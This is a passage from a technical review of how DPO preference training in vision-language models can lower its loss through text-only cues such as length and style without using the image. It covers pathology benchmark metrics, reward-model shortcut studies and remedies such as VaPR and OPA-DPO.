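| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.06 | 3.06 | 19.00 | 4.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26.61 | 16.66 | 9.95 | 3.18 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 25.87 | 16.13 | 9.74 | 3.00 |
| SlideChat | 44.72 | 41.01 | 3.71 | 2.81 |
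| WSI-LLaVA | 46.62 | 43.44 | 3.18 | 2.62 |
| Patho-R1 | 41.67 | 39.75 | 1.92 | 1.33 |
| ScaleReasoner-R1 | 21.80 | 21.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 27.39 | 27.94 | −0.55 | 0.00 |

The preprint's abstract gives 2.81% as the best result for a published model, but three general-purpose models scored higher, led by Qwen3-VL-8B at 4.32%. The filter used these same three models' answers without the slide and kept questions they tended to get wrong, so their blind scores were bound to be low. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 3.06% blind, far below the 25% expected from random guessing.

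Almost any change in its answers would then look like progress. A model with the same blind score that guessed at random whenever it received a slide would get 25% right. Its EWA would be 5.66%, higher than Qwen3-VL-8B's 4.32%. So the 4.32% is poor evidence that Qwen3-VL-8B can read slides, and 2.81% is a fairer figure for the best published model in this comparison. Asadi and colleagues filtered benchmarks in a similar way, and GPT-5.1 then scored 15.4% on the remaining microscopy questions, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

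### What the published pathology models do

The models trained specifically for pathology are less exposed to this problem, because they were not used in the filtering. The slide added little to the accuracy of most of them. Patho-R1, ScaleReasoner-R1 and MedVLM-R1, all trained with reinforcement learning, scored within two points of their blind accuracy when given the slide. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can earn a reward for the final answer by sharpening its prior. This is plausible, but they did not test the same models before reinforcement learning, so the training may not be why the slide added so little.

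The test conditions may also have disadvantaged some of these models. Those that cannot take a whole slide, including all three reinforcement-tuned ones, received 30 small tiles from it, and a majority vote decided the answer. The relevant tissue may not have been in many of the tiles. Some questions may also have been answerable without the slide. Pathologists reviewed a sample of the questions that CleanSlide took from older benchmarks, and their judgements imply that about 82% of those questions require the slide (95% confidence interval 63% to 96%).

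EAGLE, a pathology model tuned with preference alignment, did much better on slides from outside the archive. On 7,274 questions about a breast-cancer collection called BCNB, it scored 55.64% with the slide and 42.81% without. Its EWA was 12.48% on that collection and 14.28% on 240 questions from another. A preference-trained model can therefore make substantial use of the image, but we have no test of EAGLE from before that training, so we don't know what the training contributed.

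BCNB also shows a weakness in EWA, which can be zero either because a model ignores the image or because it misreads it. SmartPath-R1 scored 51.21% without the slide and 48.16% with it, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The slide made its answers less accurate, but its EWA is zero because the formula treats every loss as no gain.

A high blind score also does not imply a low EWA. When Zhang and colleagues trained a version of SlideChat on CleanSlide's own training questions, its blind score rose from 41.01% to 56.12% and its EWA rose from 2.81% to 9.40%. The model had become better at answering without the slides and also got more from them.

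### Paired sensitivity and directional accuracy

EWA depends on the difference between two averages, and a blank is not a realistic alternative to a slide. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compare pairs of real slides. They use these pairs for training too, in a method called Pair-DPO. The slides in a pair come from different patients with the same type of cancer, treated at the same institution. According to the reports, one slide, $m$, has a finding such as necrosis and the other, $m'$, does not.

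Paired sensitivity measures how far the model's probabilities move between the two slides. For each answer option $a$, take the difference in probability, ignore its sign, and add up the differences. The score is the average over all pairs:

$$\text{Sens} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a \big|\,p_\theta(a \mid m, q) - p_\theta(a \mid m', q)\,\big|\right].$$

The measure runs from 0, when the slides make no difference, to 2, when the model is certain of a different answer for each. If the probability of "present" falls from 0.60 to 0.52 and that of "absent" rises from 0.40 to 0.48, the pair contributes 0.16. Accuracy would not reflect this shift, because the model answers "present" both times.

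But a model can be sensitive to the wrong things. Two slides may differ in staining or in the amount of tissue, and a model that reacts to these can have a high paired sensitivity without recognising necrosis at all. Directional accuracy is meant to catch this. Let $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$ be the model's answers for $m$ and $m'$, and let $y$ be the correct answer for $m$. Then

$$\text{Dir} = \Pr\big[\hat y = y \;\big|\; \hat y \neq \hat y',\; y \in \{\hat y, \hat y'\}\big].$$

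Among pairs where the model gave $y$ to only one of the two slides, this measure is how often it gave $y$ to the right one. If the changes in its answer have nothing to do with the finding, it picks the right slide half the time.

Directional accuracy has the opposite weakness, since it leaves out every pair on which the model gave the same answer twice. A model that changes its answer on only 3 of 1,000 pairs, correctly each time, has a directional accuracy of 100%, so the two measures have to be read together. Even a model that read every slide perfectly would not change its answer on every pair, because the labels come from reports on the whole specimen and a single slide may not include the part with the finding.

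Zhang and colleagues report both measures for their own model after ordinary fine-tuning on CleanSlide, before any training on pairs, but report neither for the published pathology models. Their model's paired sensitivity was 0.072, which means that swapping the slide moved less than 4% of the probability from some options to others. Its directional accuracy was 59.1% (95% confidence interval 51.9% to 66.1%), so the changes followed the finding only somewhat more often than chance.

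Paired sensitivity was much higher on part of *NaturalBench*, at 0.430 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 1.129 for Qwen3-VL-8B, both without extra training. Those questions are about visible facts in everyday photos and often have only two possible answers, so the higher values do not mean that these models would respond as strongly to a slide.

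## Why can the training loss fall without the image?

DPO's loss on a response pair depends only on the margin between the two implicit rewards. A margin that comes from the wording of the responses lowers the loss just as much as one that comes from the image. A model can therefore reach a low loss on its training pairs without learning which response fits which image.

### Splitting the reward

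To see where a margin comes from, we can write the implicit reward as a text part, which depends only on the question and the response, plus an image part, which covers everything else:

$$\hat r(m,q,y) = \bar r(q,y) + \delta(m,q,y).$$

Zhang and colleagues, who built CleanSlide, use a similar split to explain their training on pairs of slides. One natural choice is to let $\bar r(q,y)$ be the response's average reward over many images, so that $\delta$ is what a particular image adds to or subtracts from that average. The algebra is the same for other choices.

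For a response pair, the margin is then

$$M(m) = \underbrace{\bar r(q,y_w) - \bar r(q,y_l)}_{T} \;+\; \underbrace{\delta(m,q,y_w) - \delta(m,q,y_l)}_{V(m)}.$$

Both responses share the same image and question, so any term that depends only on the image and question, such as the partition function, cancels. The text margin $T$ does not cancel, because the responses are different texts. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-(T+V(m))})$, so raising $T$ by one lowers it exactly as much as raising the image margin $V(m)$ by one.

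In the earlier example of the crowded street, a model that has learned only to favour hedged descriptions such as "possibly in Hong Kong" could have a text margin of 3 and an image margin of 0. Its loss on the pair would fall from 0.693 to $\log(1+e^{-3})$, or about 0.049, a 93% reduction without using the photo.

These rewards already include the factor $\beta$. With the value of 0.1 that Wang and colleagues used, a margin of 3 means that the log-odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have moved by 30. If each response has 100 tokens, an average change of only 0.15 in each token's log-probability is enough to produce this shift.

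The text margin also affects what the model can still learn from the pair. The gradient of the loss, which determines the next update, is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\,\sigma(-M)\,\big(\nabla T + \nabla V(m)\big).$$

The weight $\sigma(-M)$ multiplies both parts of the gradient. It is 0.5 at the start of training and about 0.047 once the margin $M$ reaches 3. So if the model reaches that margin from the wording alone, the weight on the image part falls to less than a tenth of its initial value, even though the model has learned nothing from the image.

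### One response and two images

The text part drops out if we keep the response fixed and compare two images instead:

$$\hat r(m,q,y_w) - \hat r(m',q,y_w) = \delta(m,q,y_w) - \delta(m',q,y_w).$$

If the model's reward ignores the image, this difference is zero however strongly the model prefers hedged answers. The loss on the comparison stays at 0.693 and the weight at 0.5 until the image affects the reward. Wang and colleagues' method, mDPO, adds a loss of this kind to ordinary DPO. A larger text margin can still lower the ordinary term, but for a text-only solution with $T=3$, the two terms now total about 0.742 instead of 0.049.

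Whatever the two images share also cancels out. Zhang and colleagues pair slides of the same cancer, so the model cannot lower the loss by learning how common a finding is in that cancer.

### What the ideal solution would do

DPO's ideal solution still uses the image. Suppose a cue in the text identifies the preferred response in 90% of pairs. A model that relies only on this cue does best with a margin of $\log 9$, about 2.20, in the direction of the cue, which gives an average loss of 0.325. A larger margin would raise the average loss, because it would add more loss on the 10% of pairs where the cue is wrong than it would remove on the other 90%. A model that also used the images could get those pairs right and bring the loss closer to zero.

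Using the image lowers the best achievable loss if the image helps predict the label beyond what the question and both responses reveal. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) express this as the ratio of the information the image adds about the label to the uncertainty the text leaves. The ratio is 0 when the image adds nothing, so an ideal model could ignore it, and 1 when the image removes all the remaining uncertainty.

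A wording cue that is sometimes wrong also leaves more training signal for learning from the image than in the earlier example. If the cue is right for 90% of pairs and the margin is 2.20, the average weight is 0.18, and half of it comes from the 10% of pairs where the cue is wrong. The earlier fall to 0.05 applies to pairs that the wording ranks correctly with a margin of 3.

But this ideal applies to new pairs, and a model trains on a limited set. If each pair of responses appears with only one image, a large enough model can memorise which text won and bring the training loss close to zero without using the image. Wang and colleagues trained on their 10,000 pairs three times, so some memorisation was possible. They attribute the problem to a gap between what DPO should do in theory and what it does in practice, and argue that poor data may not be the only cause. The difference between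 new pairs and a limited training set supports a version of that claim, because a model can reach a low training loss while ignoring the image, even though the loss does not reward ignoring it.

### Why training may find the text solution first

Suppose the text part $T$ and the image part $V$ of the margin each grow at a fixed speed multiplied by the shared weight $\sigma(-M)$, and $T$ grows ten times as fast. When the margin reaches 3, $T$ is 2.73 and $V$ is 0.27. More training helps little, because going from a margin of 3 to 6 takes about 17 times as long as going from 0 to 3, and the image part is still only one eleventh of the total. This assumes that the text cue is right on every pair. Where it is wrong, the weight stays high and training still pushes the model to learn from the image.

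*Gradient Starvation* (2020) studies this effect in networks trained with cross-entropy, which for two classes has the same form as the DPO loss. In one toy task, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two classes of points on a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, though only by a small margin, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training did not help, and neither did dropout, weight decay or switching to Adam, an optimiser that partly compensates for small gradients. A penalty on large outputs helped because it limited the response to the stronger feature, which let the response to the weaker one grow.

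The same paper proves that, for two overlapping features, strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. So the network can still neglect the weaker feature at the end of training. The proof is for a very wide network that behaves almost linearly, which is far simpler than a VLM.

A network can also come to rely on a less predictive feature because it is easier to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, and finds that ease can outweigh accuracy. A VLM might therefore rely on an easily extracted text cue that is right 85% of the time instead of visual evidence that is right 95% of the time. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) found similar behaviour in networks with two kinds of input. When trained on tasks such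 as recognising a digit from a coloured and a gray picture, many came to rely on one input and ignore the other.

Li and colleagues point out that an image carries far more fine-grained detail than the accompanying text, including shapes, textures and backgrounds, and suggest that this makes text-only cues easier for a VLM to learn. To learn from the street photo, the model has to connect the absence of vehicles to particular words in one response, whereas it can pick up on a hedge from the text alone.

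The language model also has a head start because it learns from text before it sees images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) compared a model trained on text and images from the beginning with models first trained on up to 800 billion tokens of text alone. The visual layers produced much smaller outputs in the models trained on text first. The paper attributes this to existing language priors, which it says dominate the joint training. This finding is about pretraining rather than preference training, though, and a layer with small outputs can still change an answer.

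Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *P$^2$-DPO* that the image signal is weak from the first step if the preference pairs are made by editing a response's text. They divide the model's parameters into mainly visual and mainly linguistic ones. The update to the visual parameters depends on the gradient for the chosen response minus the gradient for the rejected one. They expect these gradients to largely cancel because both responses rest on similar visual evidence.

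Even if two responses depend on the image equally, their gradients may not cancel, because gradients of equal size cancel only if they point in the same direction. "The hydrant has a yellow cap" and "the hydrant has a red cap" depend on the image to about the same degree, but the two colour words can push the visual parameters in different directions. The cancellation comes mostly from the words the two sentences share.

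The same paper also claims that the weight vanishes when the reference model would almost never write the chosen response, because dividing by the response's tiny probability makes the implicit reward infinite. But at the start of training, the model being trained gives the response the same tiny probability as the reference model does, so the ratio is 1, the reward is 0 and the weight is 0.5, as for any other pair.

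### How far the explanation has support

In the closest tests, Li and colleagues trained reward models from InternVL2-8B on three preference datasets, using the same logistic loss on reward differences. When they removed the images only at test time, accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset fell by just 2.8 percentage points on average. So these models had learned to rank most pairs by their text, even though the images were available throughout training.

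To test whether the difficulty of reading images was responsible, one experiment let the models divide each image into more sub-images, which gave them finer detail. Accuracy on pairs from the training dataset stayed about the same. Accuracy on pairs from other datasets generally rose, except for models trained on VLFeedback, which already transferred fairly well. But the models still did much worse on pairs that a text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right, and going from six to twelve sub-images barely reduced that gap. Finer detail helps somewhat, but this experiment provides little evidence about which part the model learns first.

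Another of their experiments gives better support. They trained a text-only reward model alongside the main one and gave less weight to pairs on which the text-only model had a relatively low loss. With the same data, average accuracy on pairs from other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training datasets fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%. The preference data evidently contained useful information that ordinary training had not used. All these models went through the data only once, so ordinary training might have used more of that information if it had run longer.

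Zhang and colleagues tried longer training on CleanSlide. A further 3,000 updates of ordinary fine-tuning raised their model's paired sensitivity only from 0.072 to 0.082. With an added loss that compared two slides, 2,000 updates raised it to 0.108. Their ordinary loss rewarded the correct answer and did not compare two responses, so this was not a test of DPO. But a model can lower that loss through its prior, much as it can lower the DPO loss.

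None of these experiments tracked the text and image parts of the margin during DPO. One could track them by pausing training at intervals and computing each pair's margin with its own image and with images from other pairs. The average margin over the other images would estimate $T$, and subtracting that average from the margin with the pair's own image would estimate $V(m)$. If the explanation is right, $T$ should rise first, and $V(m)$ should level off early for pairs where $T$ already makes the loss small.

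### Penalising a sentence for every image

A text margin can grow because $\bar r(q,y_w)$ rises or because $\bar r(q,y_l)$ falls. In practice, the chosen response often becomes less likely along with the rejected one. Lowering $\bar r(q,y_l)$ penalises the rejected response whatever the image shows. In the street example, the description with a car, a truck and dense traffic becomes less likely both for the original photo $m$, where it is false, and for the second image $m'$, which does show traffic.

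The table compares a model that learned only from the text with one that learned only from the image. The losses for $m'$ are for the case where an annotator labelled the traffic description as better.

| What the model learned | Margin for $m$ | Loss for $m$ | Margin for $m'$ | Loss for $m'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only: $T=3$, $V=0$ | 3 | 0.049 | 3 | 3.049 |
| Image only: $T=0$, $V(m)=3$, $V(m')=-3$ | 3 | 0.049 | −3 | 0.049 |

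If the training set contains only $m$, the two models have the same loss. The text-only model's implicit rewards give a 95% probability that the umbrella description is better for $m'$, although that image has no umbrella.

The text-only model may still favour the traffic description over the umbrella one when shown $m'$. Implicit rewards measure changes from the reference model, and a text margin multiplies the odds between two responses by the same factor for every image. If the reference model strongly favoured the traffic description for $m'$, that factor may not be large enough to reverse the preference.

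A broad penalty on naming objects should make a model mention fewer real objects as well as fewer invented ones. Wang and colleagues' results on AMBER show little sign of this. After ordinary DPO, Bunny's coverage of the objects present fell only from 75.6% to 74.1%, and LLaVA-1.5's rose from 51.8% to 55.1%. The share of mentioned objects that were invented fell for both models. These results could still miss a narrower penalty, on objects that models often mention but that are rarely present, because it would hardly affect coverage.

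## What in the preference data reveals the better answer without the image?

In three commonly used preference datasets, the text of the two responses is enough to identify the preferred one in about nine out of ten pairs. A text-only cue is any property of the text that predicts which response is preferred, such as length, tone or an unnecessary detail. Many of these cues come from how developers build the pairs, for example when one writer supplies the chosen responses and another the rejected ones.

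### Training a reward model without images

Li and colleagues measured the cues by training their InternVL2-8B reward models with and without the images. They replaced the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a single score, then counted how often the chosen response in a held-out pair got the higher score.

The three datasets come from different procedures. For VLFeedback, GPT-4V judged four responses to each of about 80,000 instructions. POVID takes standard answers as the chosen responses and injects errors into them to produce the rejected ones. In RLHF-V, the chosen responses are human-written corrections. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

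| Training | Test | VLFeedback (%) | POVID (%) | RLHF-V (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Without images | With images | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| With images | Without images | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. On POVID, the text-only model got about two of the 400 test pairs wrong. On RLHF-V, the model with images got about six more of the 400 pairs right than the text-only model, a difference too small to rule out chance.

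The labels may still depend on the images. RLHF-V's annotators had to look at the photos to find the mistakes they corrected. But removing a false claim may also leave a shorter or more careful sentence, and a model can learn to recognise corrected sentences by those traits without knowing what was false. Some of the text-only accuracy may also be legitimate, because a response that contradicts itself or doesn't answer the question is worse whatever the image shows.

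### When the cues stop working

Li and colleagues tested each reward model on the two datasets it had not been trained on, and average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%, even with the images available. The model trained on POVID dropped from 100% on its own test pairs to 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing. General knowledge about good answers should help on other datasets too, so these drops suggest that the models also relied on patterns specific to their training data.

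Dataset size doesn't explain this. When Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback to 3,000 instructions, the resulting model still averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for the full set. The POVID model, trained on more than 16,000 instructions, averaged 53.9%.

To connect the drop to text-only cues, they defined shortcut-failure degradation (SFD). They train a text-only reward model on the same data as the ordinary one and use it to divide the test pairs from another dataset into those it ranks correctly and those it gets wrong. SFD is the difference in the ordinary model's accuracy between the two groups:

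$$\text{SFD} = \text{Acc}_{\text{text-only right}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{text-only wrong}}.$$

An ordinary model that judged mainly by the image should be about as accurate where the text-only model is right as where it is wrong. Across the six combinations of training and test data, SFD, the difference between these two accuracies, ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. A model with the average SFD might, for example, be 85% accurate where the text-only model is right and 45.5% accurate where it is wrong.

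SFD probably overstates the role of text somewhat. The text-only model is likely to fail on pairs that are hard to judge or wrongly labelled, and the ordinary model would do badly on those even if it used the images. But difficulty should only pull accuracy towards 50%, not far below it, and it doesn't explain why a model with perfect accuracy on POVID transfers so poorly.

### Length and injected errors

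Length is the easiest cue to measure. The chosen response is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V's training pairs and 59.8% of VLFeedback's, but in only 31.5% of POVID's. A model that learned from POVID to favour shorter responses would therefore tend to pick the rejected response on RLHF-V.

Length alone can't explain the text-only models' accuracy. Always choosing the shorter response would be right on at most 68.5% of POVID's training pairs, far below the text-only model's 99.5% on the test pairs. Li and colleagues also removed test pairs until length no longer favoured the chosen response, and the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly.

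The injected errors in POVID also often add description unrelated to the question, as Li and colleagues found. In an example from *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025), the question is how many planes are visible, and the chosen response says that there are four. A rejected response might say that there are seven in the sky, each leaving a bright white trail. The trails are irrelevant to the question, so a model can learn to reject answers with this kind of extra detail without counting the planes.

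Li and colleagues slightly reworded the two responses in one POVID-style pair so that this cue no longer helped. Both the text-only model and the one with images then failed to score the correct response higher. A single constructed example is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows the failure in a case where the picture makes the right answer clear.

### When different writers supply the two responses

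Suppose one writer supplies all the chosen responses and another supplies all the rejected ones. Let $p_w(y \mid m,q)$ and $p_l(y \mid m,q)$ be the probabilities that each of them would write $y$ about image $m$. The reward that best fits such pairs under the Bradley-Terry model is

$$r^*(m,q,y) = \log \frac{p_w(y \mid m,q)}{p_l(y \mid m,q)} + C(m,q),$$

where $C(m,q)$ is the same for both responses and cancels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, prove a closely related result for the loss they use to train reward models.

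This reward reflects every difference between the writers. If the first writer mentions invented objects less often, the reward is higher for responses without them. If the first writer also uses the phrase "appears to" ten times as often, and the writers are otherwise alike, the reward for a response with that phrase is $\log 10$, or about 2.3, higher than for one without it. This increase is part of the ideal reward, so collecting more pairs from the same two writers won't remove it.

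*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* describes a small reward model trained to prefer human captions over a VLM's captions of the same images. It scored 0.36 on Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing would score about 0.5. When choosing among several generated captions, it favoured captions with more hallucinations in every setting. Human captions may well be more accurate on average, but the model had evidently learned a different feature of them.

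Preferred and rejected responses can also tend to come from different models when people rank the responses by hand. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that the responses in MM-RLHF, another preference dataset, come from a fixed set of models. The stronger models win more often, so their style becomes a sign of the better answer. In parts of the data for another reward model, IXC-2.5-Reward, a single model wrote all the rejected responses.

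To reduce this problem, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had one randomly selected model write all the initial candidates for each prompt. GPT-5.2 then scored them with access to a reference answer. A reward model trained on 50,000 of the resulting pairs scored 75.9% on VL-RewardBench and 77.1% on MM-RLHF's own benchmark. One trained on 50,000 MM-RLHF pairs scored 51.2% and 94.7%. The second model probably learned something specific to MM-RLHF's data, since it did very well on that project's benchmark but barely beat chance on VL-RewardBench.

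*DT2IT-MRM* does not isolate the effect of having one model write both responses, so the higher VL-RewardBench score may be due as much to better labels or different prompts. Some pairs also still come from two different models, because when all the candidates for a prompt are poor, a proprietary model uses the reference answer to write a better one.

### Giving more weight to pairs that text gets wrong

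Li and colleagues think it is impractical to find and remove every cue by hand, so they reweight the pairs instead, with the help of the text-only copy that they train alongside the reward model. Writing $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss with the image and $\mathcal{L}_t$ for the loss without it, they give the pair the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

in the training of the copy with images. They treat $w$ as a fixed number when they compute the update, so the model can't reduce its loss by manipulating the weights. After training, they discard the text-only copy, and the remaining model costs no more to run than an ordinary one.

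At the start, both copies have a loss of about 0.693, so the weight is 0.5. Suppose the text-only copy learns that unrequested detail marks the wrong answer, and its loss on the pair about the planes falls to 0.05. If the copy with images still has a loss of 0.693, the pair's weight is only about 0.07. In another pair, the better answer might be the one with unrequested detail, which could leave the text-only copy with a loss of 2 and give the pair a weight of about 0.74. The copy with images then learns mostly from the second pair.

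Reweighting raised average accuracy on the other datasets to 78.5% and lowered SFD in all six combinations. Smaller versions of InternVL2 also improved, by 6.4 points at two billion parameters and 6.8 at four billion. But the method may also give extra weight to pairs that annotators labelled wrongly, because a text-only model will often have a high loss on them.

Li and colleagues also used the reward models to select answers. InternVL2-8B generated 64 responses to each question, the reward model selected one, and GPT-4o graded it. The table shows scores with ordinary training first, then with reweighting. MM-Vet tests a mixture of visual skills, and MMHal-V is a version of MMHalBench in which the grader is also given the image.

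| Reward model trained on | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | 49.0 → 50.2 | 80.5 → 84.7 | 3.70 → 3.74 |
| POVID | 46.7 → 47.3 | 69.6 → 73.8 | 3.43 → 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | 39.9 → 44.5 | 73.1 → 79.6 | 3.55 → 3.61 |

Reweighting improved all nine scores, though some gains are tiny. The ordinary models trained on RLHF-V and POVID each made one score clearly worse than no selection. With 64 responses to choose from, a reward model that favours a superficial feature has many chances to select a wrong answer with that feature. Yet a model that relies heavily on text-only cues can still be useful for some purposes. The ordinary POVID model ranked RLHF-V pairs no better than chance, but it raised the MMHal-V score from 3.26 to 3.43.

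### From reward models to DPO

A reward model only scores responses, while a model trained with DPO writes them. But both use the same loss function on differences in reward, so a cue that lowers one model's loss can lower the other's too. The amount of information in the text also depends on the pairs, not on which model trains on them.

However, these percentages don't apply to DPO, so the 39.5-point SFD does not mean that a DPO-trained model would lose 39.5 points when a text-only cue fails. Li and colleagues' reward models had to learn a new scoring layer from the preference pairs, while the reward in DPO is the change from a reference model that can already answer questions about images. A DPO-trained model may learn to write shorter answers and still read the image as well as before, but a reward model that scores shorter answers higher will rank some pairs wrongly.

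*Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a common shortcut in DPO for medical models, in which developers use reference answers from an existing dataset as the chosen responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. The reference answers are often short and structured, while the model tends to write longer explanations.

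When Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues trained with DPO on such pairs, the model's answers moved towards the length of the references. The model also got better at giving the chosen response the higher implicit reward, but its medical accuracy did not improve along with this. They call this stylistic reward hacking. One would expect this failure from the formula for two writers, and here it appears in the model's own answers.

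They also compared how three trained models changed the probabilities of words in radiology reports. Of the three, the DPO-trained model raised the probability of the medical words most in 14.0% of correct reports, and the model trained with their own method did so in 59.0%. An even split would be about 33%. Their method rewards only the words that differ between the two responses, which in their pairs are the clinically important ones, so its high share is partly a result of its design. DPO's low share is more informative, because nothing in its loss directs the reward to those words.

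Wadhawan and colleagues tracked DPO's reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. On POVID it quickly reached 100%, which they attribute to differences in style and length between the chosen and rejected responses. Li and colleagues' text-only result on the same dataset makes this explanation plausible. The rapid rise alone would not be enough to support it, since a model could also reach 100% quickly by spotting errors that are obvious in the image.

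### Changing only the relevant fact

If differences in style cause the problem, one solution is to make the two responses almost identical. For their dataset, VaPR, Wadhawan and colleagues started with correct answers from LLaVA's training data and had GPT-4o rewrite them with an error relevant to the question. In the example with the planes, "four" becomes "six" and the rest of the sentence stays the same, so a reader needs the image to know which number is right.

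They compared 30,000 such pairs with other datasets. Edit distance is the number of words one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and the length difference is in tokens. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer.

| Dataset | Average edit distance | Average length difference | Chosen longer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 3 | 21 |
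| POVID | 30 | 16 | 24 |
| HA-DPO | 49 | 18 | 41 |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 | 45 |
| CSR | 97 | 27 | 38 |

VaPR's chosen and rejected responses are by far the most similar, but Wadhawan and colleagues still list the rejected response as longer in 79% of pairs, by one token on average, and the chosen response as longer in the other 21%. These shares add up to 100%, so any pairs of equal length must be counted in one of them, and the true imbalance may be smaller. Even a small difference in length can be a strong cue if the same side is nearly always longer.

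A text-only model might also identify the rejected response because it is less likely. If a photo shows a man beside a baby elephant in the water, an editor may have to describe him somewhere less natural to make the answer wrong. The language prior then already gives the correct response a higher probability. Measuring how well a text-only model ranks VaPR pairs would show how much this matters, but Wadhawan and colleagues report edit distance and length instead.

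DPO on VaPR raised the NaturalBench score of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 from 12.7 to 14.5, while a public model trained on POVID scored 13.1. The 13-billion-parameter version improved from 14.9 to 18.2, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved only from 32.0 to 32.8. Ordinary fine-tuning on VaPR lowered the scores of all three models, so DPO's comparison with a wrong answer seems to matter.

These gains may come from correcting a bias towards "yes", which can raise a model's NaturalBench score even if the model uses the image no better. The VaPR-trained models answered "yes" less often, and Wadhawan and colleagues had balanced the "yes" and "no" answers among the yes/no questions in their data.

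*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* uses a simple program to make similar edits, such as changing the red fence in "two brown horses beside a red fence" to blue. The text keeps its length in about two thirds of the pairs, and in the rest the rejected version is about 5% shorter. This small difference was enough for the trained reward models to learn a length bias, but the bias had opposite signs in the 2-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. The direction of a bias in the data therefore does not always predict the direction of the bias a model learns.

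### Responses the model would never write

Off-policy data, meaning responses from people or other models, can cause a separate problem even without text-only cues. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that a model learns little from a chosen response it would almost never write. They call a response on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above a small threshold.

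Their argument begins with the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the reference model gave a response zero probability, the penalty would be infinite if the trained model gave it any. But language models give every word some probability, so in practice very unlikely responses are hard but not impossible to learn.

The practical difficulty arises because DPO rewards relative changes. The earlier margin of 3 is a change of 30 in the log-odds. If a chosen response of 100 tokens supplies the whole change evenly, each token becomes about 1.35 times as likely. A word with a probability of 0.4 rises to 0.54, but one with a probability of 0.001 rises only to 0.00135. By then the pair has little weight left in training, and the model would still almost never write the second word. Real training pushes harder on unlikely words than this even split assumes, so the example exaggerates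 the problem somewhat.

Yang and colleagues found the expected pattern in 200 responses that GPT-4V had substantially revised. Ordinary DPO hardly changed the model's average log-probability for the revised text. Their remedy, OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment before DPO), makes the corrections more likely before the comparison begins:

1. The model answers questions about a set of images.
2. GPT-4V identifies hallucinated sentences and corrects them with as few changes as possible.
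3. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to write both the corrected answers and a set of reference answers.
4. The fine-tuned model becomes the starting point and the reference model for preference training, with its earlier answers as the rejected responses.

The last step also includes an image comparison and an anchor. The table shows hallucination rates and coverage for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 trained on 4,800 examples.

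| Training | AMBER rate (%) | AMBER coverage (%) | Object HalBench rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 |
| Preference training only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| Both | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 |

Adding fine-tuning to preference training roughly halved the hallucination rate and hardly changed coverage, so the extra improvement does not come from mentioning fewer of the objects present. Preference training itself did reduce coverage by about four points.

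It is less clear that fine-tuning made the preference training more effective. On AMBER, fine-tuning alone lowered the rate by 11.5 points and preference training alone by 12.1. Together they lowered it by 23.1, about the sum of the two, so fine-tuning on correct answers may have helped independently of preference training. Results from the 13-billion-parameter model better support Yang and colleagues' claim, since preference training lowered its AMBER rate by 4.3 points without prior fine-tuning and by 8.6 with it.

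OPA-DPO also leaves the text of the pairs unchanged. The chosen responses are still GPT-4V's corrections or reference answers, and the rejected ones are the model's original answers. Fine-tuning makes the chosen text more likely under the model, but it doesn't remove any phrases that revealed which response was preferred. Pairs with GPT-4V's corrections contain fewer such phrases because the corrections are small, but the reference answers can differ from the model's answers in any way.

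### Does on-policy sampling remove text-only cues?

Sampling both responses from the model being trained removes one important source of cues, because the two responses don't differ systematically in style before labelling. But the labels can create new differences. If the judge favours confident or well-organised answers, the chosen responses will tend to be more confident or better organised than the rejected ones.

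Even a perfectly accurate judge's preferences contain some cues to the better answer. Suppose each sentence in a description has a 10% chance of containing an error, independently of the others. A five-sentence description then has a 41% chance of at least one error, and a ten-sentence description has a 65% chance. If the judge prefers descriptions without errors, a text-only model can predict the preferred one better than chance by choosing the shorter one. It can also learn which objects the model that wrote the descriptions tends to invent, and mark down any response that mentions them.

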